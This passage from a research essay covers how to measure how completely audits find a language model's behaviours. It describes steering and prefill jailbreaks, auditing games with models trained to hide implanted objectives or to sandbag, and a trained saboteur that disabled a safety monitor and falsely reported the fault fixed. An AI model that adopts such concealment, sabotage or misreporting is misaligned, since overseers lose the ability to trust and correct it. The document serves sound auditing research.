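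Even a full grid gives no information about dimensions that researchers left out. Munshi and colleagues tested only single text messages. If they had filled all 625 cells, they still wouldn't know what the models do in long conversations or when using tools. Adding conversation length as a third axis with five steps would reduce coverage from 100% to 20%, even though the models and the findings hadn't changed. A cell can also contain several behaviours, but MAP-Elites keeps only the highest-scoring example. Mouret and Clune acknowledge that their method cannot add new kinds of cell during a search, so it has the same weakness as any fixed list of categories.

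### The same catalogue under different inputs

All four measures depend on the range of inputs and interventions. In the ten-behaviour example, suppose the 85% mass coverage is for ordinary users' inputs. An auditor writes prompts that bring out all ten behaviours equally often. Each behaviour then makes up 10% of occurrences, so the same catalogue has a mass coverage of 40%. If the auditor's prompts also bring out ten further behaviours that users never see, count coverage drops from 40% to 20%.

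Ordinary user traffic is the natural choice for estimating which behaviours users will encounter. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI samples it for an unreleased model. The researchers take real conversations with an earlier model, remove everything after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply. Coverage then depends mainly on whether the sample is large enough and whether the auditing method notices the misbehaviour in it. After release, the researchers check "taxonomy coverage", which is whether their list of misbehaviours included every important type that occurred in real use.

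OpenAI's "challenging prompts" are real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. For types of misbehaviour whose frequency changed by at least half between models, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, against 54% for the challenging prompts. Such prompts are a poor basis for measuring mass coverage because people chose them for having produced misbehaviour, though they may well reveal more behaviours per hour of work.

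Even "ordinary traffic" needs a careful definition. Williams and colleagues left out business customers, developers using OpenAI's API, and conversations with attached files. The simulation also has to reproduce the model's tools. The simulation predicted that GPT-5.4 would misuse its search tool as a calculator in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, but the rate after release was 35.2 per 100,000, mostly because the simulated conditions differed from the real ones.

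Researchers outside the company have to rely on public conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested OpenAI models on WildChat, a collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The rates of misbehaviour they measured were typically within a factor of about three or four of the rates in current use. The errors were about 37 times larger for the six types of misbehaviour most closely connected with agents (models that carry out tasks using tools) than for the other types. WildChat contains few conversations with agents, so a catalogue based on it could have high mass coverage for chat and very low mass coverage for agents.

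An auditor such as Anthropic's Petri generates conversations designed to bring out serious misbehaviour, including situations that a real user might create once in many millions of conversations. Yet when Sheahan and Carroll ranked 11 models by their misbehaviour on WildChat, the order was almost the same as Petri's (a correlation of 0.97). They suggest that both rankings may reflect a general tendency towards safe behaviour, or that common failures may dominate Petri's overall score. Similar rankings do not mean that the two sets of prompts reveal the same behaviours.

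### Whether steered behaviour belongs to the repertoire

Researchers also have to decide whether to count behaviours that appear only when steering vectors push a model's activations outside their normal range. One argument for counting them is that steering may reveal behaviour already in the model that a prompt could also bring out. *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, which names "behavioral coverage" as one of its goals, trained 32 vectors on a chat model with the single prompt "How can I make a bomb?" Most only reworded the refusal. Two made the model answer as if the question were about a game, and two made it give real instructions and continue to help with other weapons in longer conversations. The paper suggests that a determined effort with prompts might reach the same state.

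A theoretical result gives some support to a link between steering and prompting. It concerns attention, the step in which a model combines information from different tokens. Zhu and Zhu (2026) prove in *One Token Can Be Enough* that, under certain conditions, altering the activations of one existing token has exactly the same effect on attention as adding a token to the prompt. The proof covers a single layer with everything else held fixed, and it starts from a prompt and constructs the matching intervention. To include steered behaviours in the repertoire, we would need to start from each intervention and find a matching prompt.

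Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, argue that such a prompt almost certainly doesn't exist. Possible prompts are countable (they can be numbered one after another), while activations vary continuously, so the chance that a steered state exactly matches one produced by a prompt is zero. In a test on three small models, an algorithm that tries every token in turn recovered prompts from normal activations but failed at the first token on steered ones. Mishra and colleagues also reject the view, which they associate with *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), that steering is equivalent to putting examples in the prompt.

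The proof concerns exact internal states, though, while a behaviour is a pattern in what the model does. The same reasoning would apply to a steering vector too weak to change a single word of the reply. Mishra and colleagues' results also show that different internal states can lead to the same behaviour. Forcing Llama-3-8B to begin its reply with "Here", which needs no access to the activations, raised its rate of answering harmful requests from 4% to 93%. Steering raised it to 99%. For a version of the model trained to resist interference, forcing "Here" never worked, but steering succeeded 91% of the time. Steering may be the only way to make that version answer harmful requests, although a cleverer prompt might work.

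The case against counting steered behaviour is strongest when users can only type prompts, because the intervention may have created behaviour that no user will ever see. But if a company publishes its model's weights, anyone can steer the model, and leaving out steered behaviour would understate what the model can do when other people use it.

Mishra and colleagues recommend reporting results from prompts and from internal interventions separately, which also works well for coverage. Suppose the search finds four of the original ten behaviours and two of another ten that steering adds. Coverage is then 4/10 for prompts alone and 6/20 with steering included. A behaviour found by steering also gives researchers something to look for with prompts, and if they find a prompt that produces it, it belongs in both figures. Researchers should also state how strongly they steered. *Mechanistically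 Eliciting Latent Behaviors* found useful results only at intermediate strengths, since weak vectors did nothing and strong ones produced gibberish. Without an upper limit on strength, the repertoire would include every kind of gibberish the model can produce.

### Success rates, false discoveries and effort

The attack success rate, the fraction of attempts that make a model misbehave, doesn't measure how thoroughly the model was tested, though people often report it as if it did. A hundred prompts that all ask for the same kind of forbidden recipe may succeed 90 times and reveal one behaviour. Another hundred may succeed only five times but reveal five behaviours, which gives them higher count coverage despite the lower success rate.

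Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) explain in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that a success rate estimates the probability of success for a particular distribution of harmful goals, a definition of success and a set of conditions, including how many attempts the attacker gets. Some researchers score one reply per prompt, while others take many and score the best. Taking the best of 50 replies can raise a 5% success rate to about 92% without any change in the model.

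The share of implanted errors that an auditor detects is a true coverage figure, like PROBE's count of broken policies. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) counts how many of six threat categories its search triggers at least once. It also reports how often experts reject supposed vulnerabilities and how often the remaining ones recur in independent trials.

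Those extra figures matter because a search can raise its apparent coverage by accepting bad evidence. The *false-discovery rate* is the share of catalogue entries that are not real behaviours:

$$\text{FDR} = \frac{\text{false entries}}{\text{all entries}}.$$

If the search in the ten-behaviour example had listed four real behaviours and four mistakes, its coverage would be 4/10, not 8/10, because only real behaviours count. Its false-discovery rate would be 50%. A judge that accepted every suggestion would miss no real behaviour among them, but its catalogue would be useless because it would also include every mistake.

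False discoveries also tend to become a bigger problem as a search goes on. Avestimehr and colleagues call this the contamination trap. In their notation, if a judge accepts a fraction $r$ of genuine candidates and a fraction $\delta$ of invalid ones, false entries arrive faster than new genuine ones when

$$\delta U > rM.$$

Suppose half of all candidates are invalid, and the judge accepts 2% of invalid candidates and 90% of genuine ones. Early on, when 20% of candidates are new behaviours, the search adds 18 genuine entries for every false one. When new behaviours make up only 0.5% of candidates, it adds more than two false entries for every genuine one, even though the judge is equally accurate. This assumes that few of the invalid candidates the judge accepts repeat earlier entries. A long search for the last rare behaviours therefore needs a stricter judge than a short search does, and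 researchers should measure the false-discovery rate again for the late findings.

Coverage also depends heavily on the number of tests. In Shihab and Afrin's simulated grid, the same search covered 29% of the cells after 200 tests, 82% after 1,000 and 99.8% after 4,000. Comparisons between methods therefore need equal numbers of tests, and Munshi and colleagues gave every method 15,000 queries. On Llama-3-8B, MAP-Elites filled 63% of their grid and random search filled 5%. On GPT-OSS-20B, MAP-Elites filled 36%, while PAIR, in which one model repeatedly refines its attacks on another, filled 63%. But MAP-Elites found harmful replies in twice as many cells as PAIR, so the better method depended on whether they counted filled cells or cells with harmful replies.

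## Measuring coverage on models with known, implanted behaviours

Researchers who implant behaviours in a model know how many they implanted, so they can directly calculate what fraction a discovery method finds. One group trains the model to have certain behaviours and keeps the list secret. Other people, or an automated auditor, then search the model, and the first group checks which of the behaviours they found. The resulting figure applies only to the implanted behaviours, so its usefulness depends on how closely they resemble the ones a model picks up in ordinary training.

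### SpotCheck

An early test of this kind used image classifiers, which assign labels to pictures. A classifier can do well on average and still fail on most pictures of one sort, such as zebras with people. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) defines such a blindspot as a set of images that share a recognisable feature and on which the classifier does much worse than on the rest.

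Their framework, SpotCheck, generates pictures of simple shapes and trains a classifier to detect whether each one contains a square. To implant a blindspot, they mislabelled every training picture that had a certain combination of features, such as a square and a circle. They confirmed that the classifier got 99% of the other pictures right and almost none of the blindspot pictures, so they knew all of its blindspots.

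A search method receives the classifier and some correctly labelled pictures, and returns groups of pictures that may be blindspots. Call the true blindspots $B_1, \dots, B_M$ and the returned groups $G_1, \dots, G_K$. The precision of a group is the share of its pictures that lie in a given blindspot:

$$\text{precision}(G_k, B_m) = \frac{|G_k \cap B_m|}{|G_k|}.$$

A group belongs to a blindspot if this is at least 0.8. Let $U_m$ be all the pictures in the groups that belong to $B_m$, taken together. The recall of that blindspot is the share of it that these groups contain:

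$$\text{recall}(B_m) = \frac{|U_m \cap B_m|}{|B_m|}.$$

A blindspot counts as found if its recall is also at least 0.8. The discovery rate (DR) is then count coverage, and the false-discovery rate (FDR) has groups in place of catalogue entries:

$$\text{DR} = \frac{\text{blindspots found}}{M}, \qquad \text{FDR} = \frac{\text{groups belonging to no blindspot}}{K}.$$

For example, suppose a classifier fails on all 100 zebra photographs in a collection. A search returns one group of 50 photographs, 45 of which show zebras with people, and another group of 40, 36 of which show zebras alone. Both groups have a precision of 0.9, and together they contain 81 of the 100 zebras, so the search has found the blindspot, which counts once even though the search split it in two. But a group that merges two blindspots, with equal numbers of zebras and elephants, has a precision of only 0.5 for each, so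 it counts as a false discovery. If no other group covers them, both blindspots count as missed.

Plumb and colleagues ran four search methods on 100 experimental configurations. Each configuration had its own kind of pictures and a classifier with one to three implanted blindspots. Each method could return up to ten groups. They also tried the methods on ordinary photographs, lowering the two thresholds from 0.8 to 0.5.

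| Method | DR, shapes | FDR, shapes | DR, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Spotlight | 0.79 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Domino | 0.64 | 0.07 | 0.38 |
| PlaneSpot | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.48 |

The false-discovery rates make the methods look somewhat better than they are, because they leave out configurations where a method found nothing. As the number of blindspots rose from one to three, all four methods found a smaller share of them and made more false discoveries. Merging explained a significant portion of the failures. Most methods also did worse on narrowly defined blindspots, which contain fewer images. Two settings of Spotlight had nearly the same average score, but one found the broad blindspots and the other found the narrow ones, so similar coverage can come from finding different blindspots.

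On photographs, every method found far less, even with the easier thresholds, and Domino overtook Spotlight. Plumb and colleagues give no false-discovery rate for photographs because those classifiers probably also had blindspots that nobody implanted, and the researchers had no list of them.

### Auditing games

With language models, this kind of test is usually called an auditing game. One example is Anthropic's 2025 hidden-objective test, which Marks and colleagues ran with four blind teams. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a "red team" trained a model to exploit known errors in a reward model, a program that scores responses during training, and not to reveal this objective. The errors included a preference for recipes containing chocolate. "Blue teams" then investigated the model with conversations, interpretability tools and searches of its training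 data.

Three of the four teams identified the hidden objective. The team that failed was the only one without access to the training data, which outside auditors of commercial models usually lack too. This result gives the share of teams that succeeded rather than the share of behaviours found, since all four teams were looking for the same objective. The model had more than fifty separate biases, so counting how many each team found would come closer to measuring coverage.

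In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), the blue team could not reliably identify the models that deliberately underperformed. Games with human players are also hard to repeat, because a team that knows the answer can't play the same game again and few expert auditors are available to replace it.

### Anthropic's three auditing agents

In July 2025, Anthropic replaced the human players in the Marks game with AI agents, which can restart it from scratch as often as researchers like. Its investigator agent, which had chat, data-search and interpretability tools, solved the game in 13% of runs and tended to fixate on its early hypotheses. The success rate rose to 42% when an outer program pooled the findings of many parallel runs.

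Pooling may have left some correct answers unused. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Boyer, 2025), a set of reading-group notes on the study, describes a "super-agent" that starts from ten reports. If ten independent runs each have a 13% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is $1 - 0.87^{10}$, or about 75%. If the 42% comes from this set-up, either the runs tended to fail together or the super-agent often had a report with the right answer and didn't choose it. The 13% and 42% may also be too high for a new model, because Anthropic used the same game to develop the agent and to test it.

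The breadth-first agent looks for any concerning behaviour by holding hundreds of conversations in parallel. It found 7 of 10 behaviours, each implanted in a separate test model. Ten behaviours is a small sample. If they were a random draw from a larger class, the 95% confidence interval for the discovery rate in that class would run from about 35% to 93%.

The agent also leaves people a lot to read. According to Boyer, it tried each of 255 starting instructions twice and kept the 60 most concerning of the 510 resulting conversations. A reviewer who stopped after ten might well have found fewer than seven behaviours. Boyer also notes that the researchers gave the test models their behaviours through written instructions rather than training, and that the agent sometimes used those instructions to expose a behaviour. An ordinary model has no such text describing its unknown behaviours.

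The third agent is given a description of a behaviour, such as "promotes itself", and builds a test for it. It writes prompts and a scoring method, then runs them on one model with the behaviour and one without. The test distinguished the two models in 88% of runs. This figure doesn't measure how well the agent discovers behaviours, because the agent was told which one to test for. The failures were concentrated in a few subtle or rare behaviours, which Boyer lists as self-promotion, writing code that only passes particular tests, and deliberately poor research.

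### AuditBench

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 test models from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open model from Meta, by implanting each of 14 behaviours in four ways. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user or trying to form an emotional bond, appear in most conversations. Others appear only in particular settings, such as favouring Russia's interests when discussing policy, or giving only positive feedback to people who say they are researchers at Anthropic.

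The four versions combine two ways of implanting a behaviour with two ways of training the model not to confess to it. The researchers first trained the model either on conversations that demonstrate the behaviour (transcript distillation) or on 40,000 invented documents that describe the model as having it (synthetic-document training). They then trained it against confessing, either on examples of evasive answers alone or with KTO, a method that also penalises confessions. Without the second step, the document-trained models confessed to their behaviour in about 51% of test prompts and the transcript-trained ones in about 9%. After KTO, the rates were around 2% and 1%.

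The searcher was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model it was investigating, and in 12 of the 13 tool configurations it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it gave up to ten guesses at the hidden behaviour, and a judge counted the run as a success if any guess was right. There were 16 runs for each combination of model and configuration, or 11,648 in total.

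| What the agent could use | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Chat alone | 35.5% |
| Chat plus text completion, user sampling or prefilling | 34.5–35.0% |
| Chat plus scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Chat plus scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Chat plus scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Chat plus summaries of Petri conversations | 30.9% |
| Chat plus steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

Text completion has the model continue raw text without the usual chat format. User sampling has it write the user's message instead of the reply, and prefilling makes its reply begin with words the agent chose. None of them helped until the researchers added a scaffold, in which a helper model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts and returns all the results at once. (An earlier version, published in March 2026, gave about 37% for chat alone. The figures above come from a later round of experiments, after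 the researchers corrected some faulty training data.)

User sampling was especially good at exposing the model that praised Anthropic's researchers. When the model wrote users' messages, many of the users said they worked at Anthropic, because its training conversations had included such people. The agent then compared how the model treated staff of different companies, and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. The agent rarely identified it with chat alone, and white-box tools, which read or change the model's internals, didn't help.

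White-box tools helped uncover one model's implanted scepticism of AI regulation. In the March results, activation oracles, which are models that describe another model's activations in words, raised the success rate on one version of the model from 0% to 88%. In the later experiments, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and 14 of 16 with the oracle, but also in 15 of 16 with scaffolded prefilling, which needs no access to activations.

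These percentages are average success rates per run, which are not quite the same as coverage. A run with one right guess and nine wrong ones counts as a complete success, so a tool could score well with a false-discovery rate of 90%. Averaging over runs also hides how much a team would find by searching repeatedly. If an agent finds one behaviour in all 16 runs and another in none, its average and its coverage after 16 runs are both 50%. If it finds each behaviour in 8 runs, the average is still 50%, but coverage after 16 runs is 100%. At up to ten guesses per run, the team would then have as many as 160 guesses to check for each model.

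### The tool-to-agent gap

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the agent by giving each tool's output to a judge and asking whether it contained good evidence of the hidden behaviour. Some tools that did well on this test didn't help the agent. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it.

Plain text completion was a useful tool, but agents never used it in two thirds of the runs that offered it. When agents had prefilling, they often made the model begin with words it would probably have written anyway. The scaffolds helped largely because they used these tools for the agent.

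Some tools also misled agents. Petri's standard scenarios mostly concern sabotage, and agents that read summaries of its conversations sent the model only about a third as many messages of their own. Half of these agents used their messages to test ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation. The summaries raised successes from 17 to 41 of 64 runs for a model that deferred to mistaken users, but lowered them from 60 to 37 for one that cared strongly about animal welfare. Steering towards honesty did more harm, because steered models often reported faults they didn't have.

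In other runs, the agent had the evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing in the expected answers. A sparse autoencoder showed an active feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code. Another model became increasingly excited over the course of a conversation. Petri's summaries described this directly, but agents reported it as sycophancy.

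The size of the gap depends on the agent, and a stronger model than Claude Haiku 4.5, which is small, would probably make better use of the same tools. But evidence can also get lost in a company's own audit, as Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) found in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They trained three versions of Claude to sabotage work at Anthropic. When asked to repair a crashing safety monitor, one of them made the monitor's detection functions return nothing and reported the problem as fixed. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 transcripts from these three models and two benign ones, without being told which was which.

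The auditor's overall report and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Its notes on individual transcripts had almost always flagged the sabotage, but it lost this evidence when it summarised thousands of transcripts, many of which showed milder faults. A human auditor who read the highest-scoring transcripts classified all five models correctly within two hours. The same search therefore found one or all three of the saboteurs, depending on who read its output. However, this was an easy test because the saboteurs did not try to hide.

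### Easier or harder than natural behaviours

The training method also affects how easily a search finds a behaviour. In AuditBench, the average success rate across tools was 51.3% for document-trained models without KTO and 22.2% for transcript-trained models with KTO, although both groups had the same implanted behaviours. In the second group, 9 of the 12 extra tools lowered the agent's success rate, and none raised it by more than 2.1 percentage points. A coverage figure from one type of test model may therefore be more than twice the figure from another.

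Implanted behaviours may be too easy to find, mainly because researchers usually add them through short, narrow training. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compares the activations of 33 models trained this way with those of the original models, and finds that the differences reveal the subject of the training even on unrelated text. A natural behaviour, which developed during training on many other things, would probably leave a much fainter trace.

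Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested this with three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They implanted each quirk by seven methods and adjusted the training so that the resulting models showed it about equally often. White-box tools still found the quirk far more easily in some models than in others. The most realistic method, which mixed the quirk into one of the model's original training stages, usually produced some of the models where it was hardest to find. The researchers also trained clean models on the altered models' replies, which passed the quirks on. Activation oracles identified the quirk 16.3% of the time in these models, compared with 41.1% in models trained directly. The models were small, with about a billion parameters, so the numbers may differ for larger ones.

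The side effects of implanting a behaviour can also raise or lower measured coverage. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, examined models trained to answer "yes" or "no" about buying a car according to a secret rule. When asked to explain a decision, one gave no reason, which is a problem for auditors who rely on conversation. A version retrained more gently could still explain its decisions. The researchers also made 163 medical models with biases about patients' race, sex or age. Among the models with the racial bias, more of the bias showed in the activations of those that had kept more medical knowledge (a correlation of 0.49). Among those with the bias about sex, less of the bias showed in the activations of those that had kept better conversational skills (−0.40).

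AuditBench trains its models not to confess their implanted behaviours, which may also make those behaviours unusually hard to find. A developer has no reason to teach a model to deny that it mentions goblins too often, so a direct question might reveal a natural quirk like this sooner than an implanted one. But a model that had learned to hide a serious fault might hide it better than these models hide theirs.

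Researchers disagree about how to make test models more realistic. *Narrow Finetuning* recommends mixing in as much unrelated training data as possible. When Szablewski and colleagues tried this, activation oracles did substantially worse in two of eight comparisons, better in two and about the same in four. Wang and colleagues advise against adding general chat data without a special reason, because it changed their models' style. For instance, bulleted lists appeared in 11.1% of the reasoning, up from 1.5% in the original model. They prefer to train on pairs of better and worse answers and then average the altered model's weights with the original's:

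$$W = (1-q)\,W_{\text{original}} + q\,W_{\text{altered}}.$$

In one model with an age bias, reducing $q$ from 1 to 0.8 left the bias about as strong and brought the model's other abilities closer to those of the original model. At 0.6, the bias was too weak for the test.

Another reply is that test models only need to show which search method is better. This works if the methods rank in the same order on real models. But Domino and Spotlight swapped ranks when Plumb and colleagues moved from shapes to photographs, and AuditBench's white-box tools helped on its easiest models and hurt on its hardest. Sheshadri and colleagues and Szablewski and colleagues both recommend testing on models made in many different ways. A method that does well on all of them is more likely to do well on a real model, though nobody knows which kind of test model real ones most resemble.

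There is also some direct evidence that these searches work on natural behaviours. Anthropic's breadth-first agent found several in Claude Opus 4, including a "spiritual bliss" state that the model's conversations could drift into.

### One behaviour is not a repertoire

Each AuditBench model has one implanted behaviour, and the agent gets ten guesses at it, but real models have many behaviours. If a model had 20 equally important ones, a report limited to ten entries could cover at most half of them, however good the search. One behaviour can also make another harder to find. An auditor that keeps only the 60 most concerning conversations might find a mild behaviour when it is the only one in a model, but miss it when the model also threatens people. SpotCheck's discovery rates fell with as few as three blindspots, so I expect a rate measured on models with a single behaviour to overestimate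 the rate for a model with hundreds.

The average also depends on which behaviours researchers choose. If Sheshadri and colleagues had replaced one behaviour that the agent never found with one that it always found, the success rate would have risen by 1/14, or about 7 percentage points. A set of implanted behaviours also leaves out whatever its makers didn't think of. Work on image classifiers is similarly biased towards familiar errors. In *CB-SLICE*, Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) still judge their search method largely by whether it recovers well-known ones.

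The obvious remedy is to implant many behaviours in one model, some common and some rare, as Marks and colleagues did with their fifty-odd biases. But implanting several behaviours reliably is difficult. When Plumb and colleagues tried to implant up to three blindspots in photograph classifiers, only 65 of 90 classifiers learned all the intended ones. Narrow blindspots failed more often as the number of blindspots per classifier rose, so the classifiers that learned all of theirs contained a disproportionate share of easy targets. Researchers need to confirm that each behaviour is present, or they may fault a search for missing a behaviour the model never learned. They also need to report how often each behaviour occurs.

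### Real behaviours scored as mistakes

A test model also has behaviours that nobody implanted. Some come from the original model and others are side effects of the implanting. If a searcher reports one of these, a scorer who checks only against the secret list of implanted behaviours will mark a correct finding as wrong.

This problem arose in AuditBench. Sheshadri and colleagues scanned 11,060 transcripts for unplanned behaviours and found that some models went on to write the user's next message after finishing their reply. This happened in 20.3% of the transcripts, almost all from models trained with KTO. The cause was the training data, where an average of 11.2% of the examples had a user's message in place of the model's reply. An agent that reported this behaviour would have been right but scored no points. After the researchers corrected the data, the rate in the worst-affected model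 fell from 66.3% to 0.6% on a targeted test, and they repeated all their experiments.

Clean comparison models help with this, because if the original model shows the same behaviour, the implanting didn't cause it. But clean models have faults too. One of the two benign models in Treutlein and colleagues' game gave a plainly false report while acting as a monitor, and the human auditor treated this as a warning sign. The auditor still put the chance that either benign model was a saboteur below 50%, compared with more than 97% for the real saboteurs.

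A more general solution is to check each reported behaviour on new data, whether or not it is on the list. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) did this in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, a study in which 15 people looked at groups of pictures that a classifier had got wrong and described where they thought it failed. The researchers collected new pictures to match each description and measured

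$$\text{gap} = \text{accuracy on the whole class} - \text{accuracy on matching pictures}.$$

A description counted as correct if the gap exceeded a chosen threshold, such as 20 percentage points. People were right more often when shown groups made by Domino or PlaneSpot than when shown random errors. The number of pictures in a group that fitted a description was not significantly related to whether the description was correct, so a group whose pictures mostly fit one description is weak evidence of a real failure.

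The same check would work for language models. A scorer could take each of an agent's ten guesses, write new prompts for it, and compare how often the behaviour appears in the test model and in a clean one. Anthropic's evaluation agent already does most of this. Guesses that pass would count as real even if nobody had implanted the behaviour, which would give a fairer false-discovery rate.

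## Estimating how many behaviours remain unfound

An ordinary model has no complete list of its behaviours to check a search against, but researchers can estimate how many the search missed from how often it found each one. If every behaviour in the catalogue turned up many times, the next one found will probably be in the catalogue already. If half the catalogue consists of singletons, behaviours found only once, the search was still finding new behaviours when it stopped, and a longer search would probably have found more.

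Ecologists have the same problem when they estimate how many insect species live in a forest from the insects they have trapped. Statisticians have worked out several formulas for it. To apply them to a language model, we treat each behaviour as a species and each find as a trapped insect. A find is one occurrence of a behaviour that a judge has recognised in a transcript.

### Estimating the unseen mass from singletons

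Suppose a search makes $n$ finds, each an independent draw in which behaviour $i$ turns up with probability $p_i$. The *unseen mass* $M_0$ is the total probability of the behaviours that never turned up, which is one minus mass coverage. The search misses behaviour $i$ every time with probability $(1-p_i)^n$, so on average

$$E[M_0] = \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^n.$$

It finds behaviour $i$ exactly once with probability $n\,p_i(1-p_i)^{n-1}$, because any one of the $n$ finds could be that behaviour while the other $n-1$ are something else. Let $f_1$ be the number of singletons. Adding up over all behaviours and dividing by $n$ gives

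$$\frac{E[f_1]}{n} = \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^{n-1}.$$

The two sums differ only in having $n$ or $n-1$ as the exponent, so for a reasonably large sample

$$M_0 \approx \frac{f_1}{n}.$$

This is the Good–Turing estimate, named after Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good, who published it in 1953. It can also be explained without algebra. If we set aside one of the $n$ finds at random, its behaviour is missing from the other $n-1$ only if the find was a singleton, which has probability $f_1/n$. As Lee and Böhme (2024) point out in *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen*, the estimate is exactly right on average for a sample of $n-1$ finds.

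Suppose a search makes 200 finds, which fall into 30 behaviours. Twelve of those behaviours turned up once and six turned up twice. The unseen mass is about 12/200, or 6%, so mass coverage is about 94%. If the search continued in the same way, about one find in 17 would be a new behaviour at first.

With only 200 finds, the figure of 94% is quite uncertain. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), which uses the same estimate for facts in training data, quotes a guarantee that holds for any set of frequencies. With probability at least $1-\gamma$, the error is no larger than

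$$\frac{1}{n} + 2.42\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\gamma)}{n}}.$$

For 200 finds and $\gamma = 0.05$, this is 36 percentage points, so mass coverage is guaranteed only to be above about 58%. Reducing the guaranteed error to one point would take about 257,000 finds. The real error is usually much smaller than the guaranteed error. A common approximation for the standard error is $\sqrt{f_1(1-f_1/n)+2f_2}\,/\,n$, where $f_2$ is the number of behaviours found exactly twice. In this example it gives 2.4 points, so mass coverage is probably between 89% and 99%.

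In 1977 Fagen and Goldman used the method to judge how complete a catalogue of an animal's behaviour was. They divided the number of behaviours seen once by the number of acts observed.

### A lower bound on the total

Count coverage is harder to estimate, because it depends on how many behaviours share the unseen mass. The usual tool is Chao1, named after the statistician Anne Chao. Schmitz and Rahmann (2025), in *A comprehensive review and evaluation of species richness estimation*, give a short derivation. Suppose all behaviours are equally common and each turns up $\lambda$ times on average. The chance that a given behaviour turns up zero times, once or twice is then about $e^{-\lambda}$, $\lambda e^{-\lambda}$ and $\lambda^2 e^{-\lambda}/2$. If $f_0$ is the unknown number of behaviours the search missed, it follows that

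$$\frac{f_1}{f_0} \approx \lambda \approx \frac{2f_2}{f_1}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad f_0 \approx \frac{f_1^2}{2f_2}.$$

Adding the $S$ behaviours already found gives the estimated total, $S + f_1^2/(2f_2)$.

The formula gives a lower bound because real behaviours are not equally common. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives $E[f_1]^2 \le 2E[f_0]E[f_2]$, so the expected number of missed behaviours is at least $E[f_1]^2/(2E[f_2])$. Very rare behaviours add a lot to $f_0$ but almost nothing to $f_1$ or $f_2$, so the formula can't account for them.

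In the example, the total is at least about $30 + 12^2/(2\times 6) = 42$, so count coverage is at most about 30/42, or 71%. *The Rest is Silence* (2025), which applies Chao1 to music, stresses that a lower bound on the total is an upper bound on coverage. Both bounds are estimates, so a different sample of 200 finds would give somewhat different numbers.

If no behaviour turned up exactly twice, the formula divides by zero. *Species richness estimation of the Afrotropical Darwin wasps (Hymenoptera, Ichneumonidae)* uses a corrected version that avoids this,

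$$S + \frac{f_1(f_1-1)}{2(f_2+1)},$$

which gives about 39 in the example.

Mass coverage of 94% and count coverage of 71% are compatible because the missing behaviours are rare. The 30 known behaviours average about 3.1% of occurrences each. If 12 others share the remaining 6%, they average 0.5% each. The gap can be wider in practice. Colwell, Guzman and colleagues (2026) collected 21,669 wasps of one subfamily in Costa Rica for *Constructing a lower-bound estimate of the global number of insect species*. DNA barcodes sorted the wasps into 1,414 species, 403 of them represented by a single wasp. Good–Turing gives a mass coverage of 98%, but Colwell and colleagues estimate that at least 2,394 such species live in the area, so count coverage is at most 59%.

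Dividing the number of known behaviours by mass coverage is therefore the wrong way to estimate the total. In the example, it gives $30/0.94$, or about 32 behaviours, which would be right only if all behaviours were equally common.

Even 42 may be far too low. If the model had another thousand behaviours that together made up 4% of occurrences, they would add about eight singletons to a sample of 200 and almost certainly no behaviour found twice, so the counts could look much the same as in the example. Count coverage would be about 3%, although mass coverage would still be well above 90%. In simulations, Schmitz and Rahmann found that methods relying on singletons often give accurate lower bounds, but tend to underestimate the total when frequencies vary widely and the sample is only 1% to 5% of the population.

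### Forecasting a longer search

An accumulation curve plots the number of distinct behaviours found against the number of finds. It rises steeply at first, because nearly every find is new, and then flattens. The order of the finds is partly random, so researchers usually shuffle them many times and average the curves. The slope at the end is about $f_1/n$, which is the Good–Turing estimate.

A flat accumulation curve can mean that a search has found everything it was able to record, which may be much less than everything there is. In *Nonaggressive behavior*, Hugo, Cristaldo and DeSouza (2020) studied a termite that lives in the nests of another termite species. From ten preliminary videos, they listed nine behaviours, such as resting, walking, reversing and attacking. Their curve indicated that about 250 observations were enough to capture all nine, and they made 1,240. But a curve for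 a fixed list has to flatten once every behaviour on the list has been seen. Hugo and colleagues also saw 33 instances of a behaviour that wasn't on the list, in which invading workers attacked by a host dropped a fecal pellet in front of the host's head and escaped.

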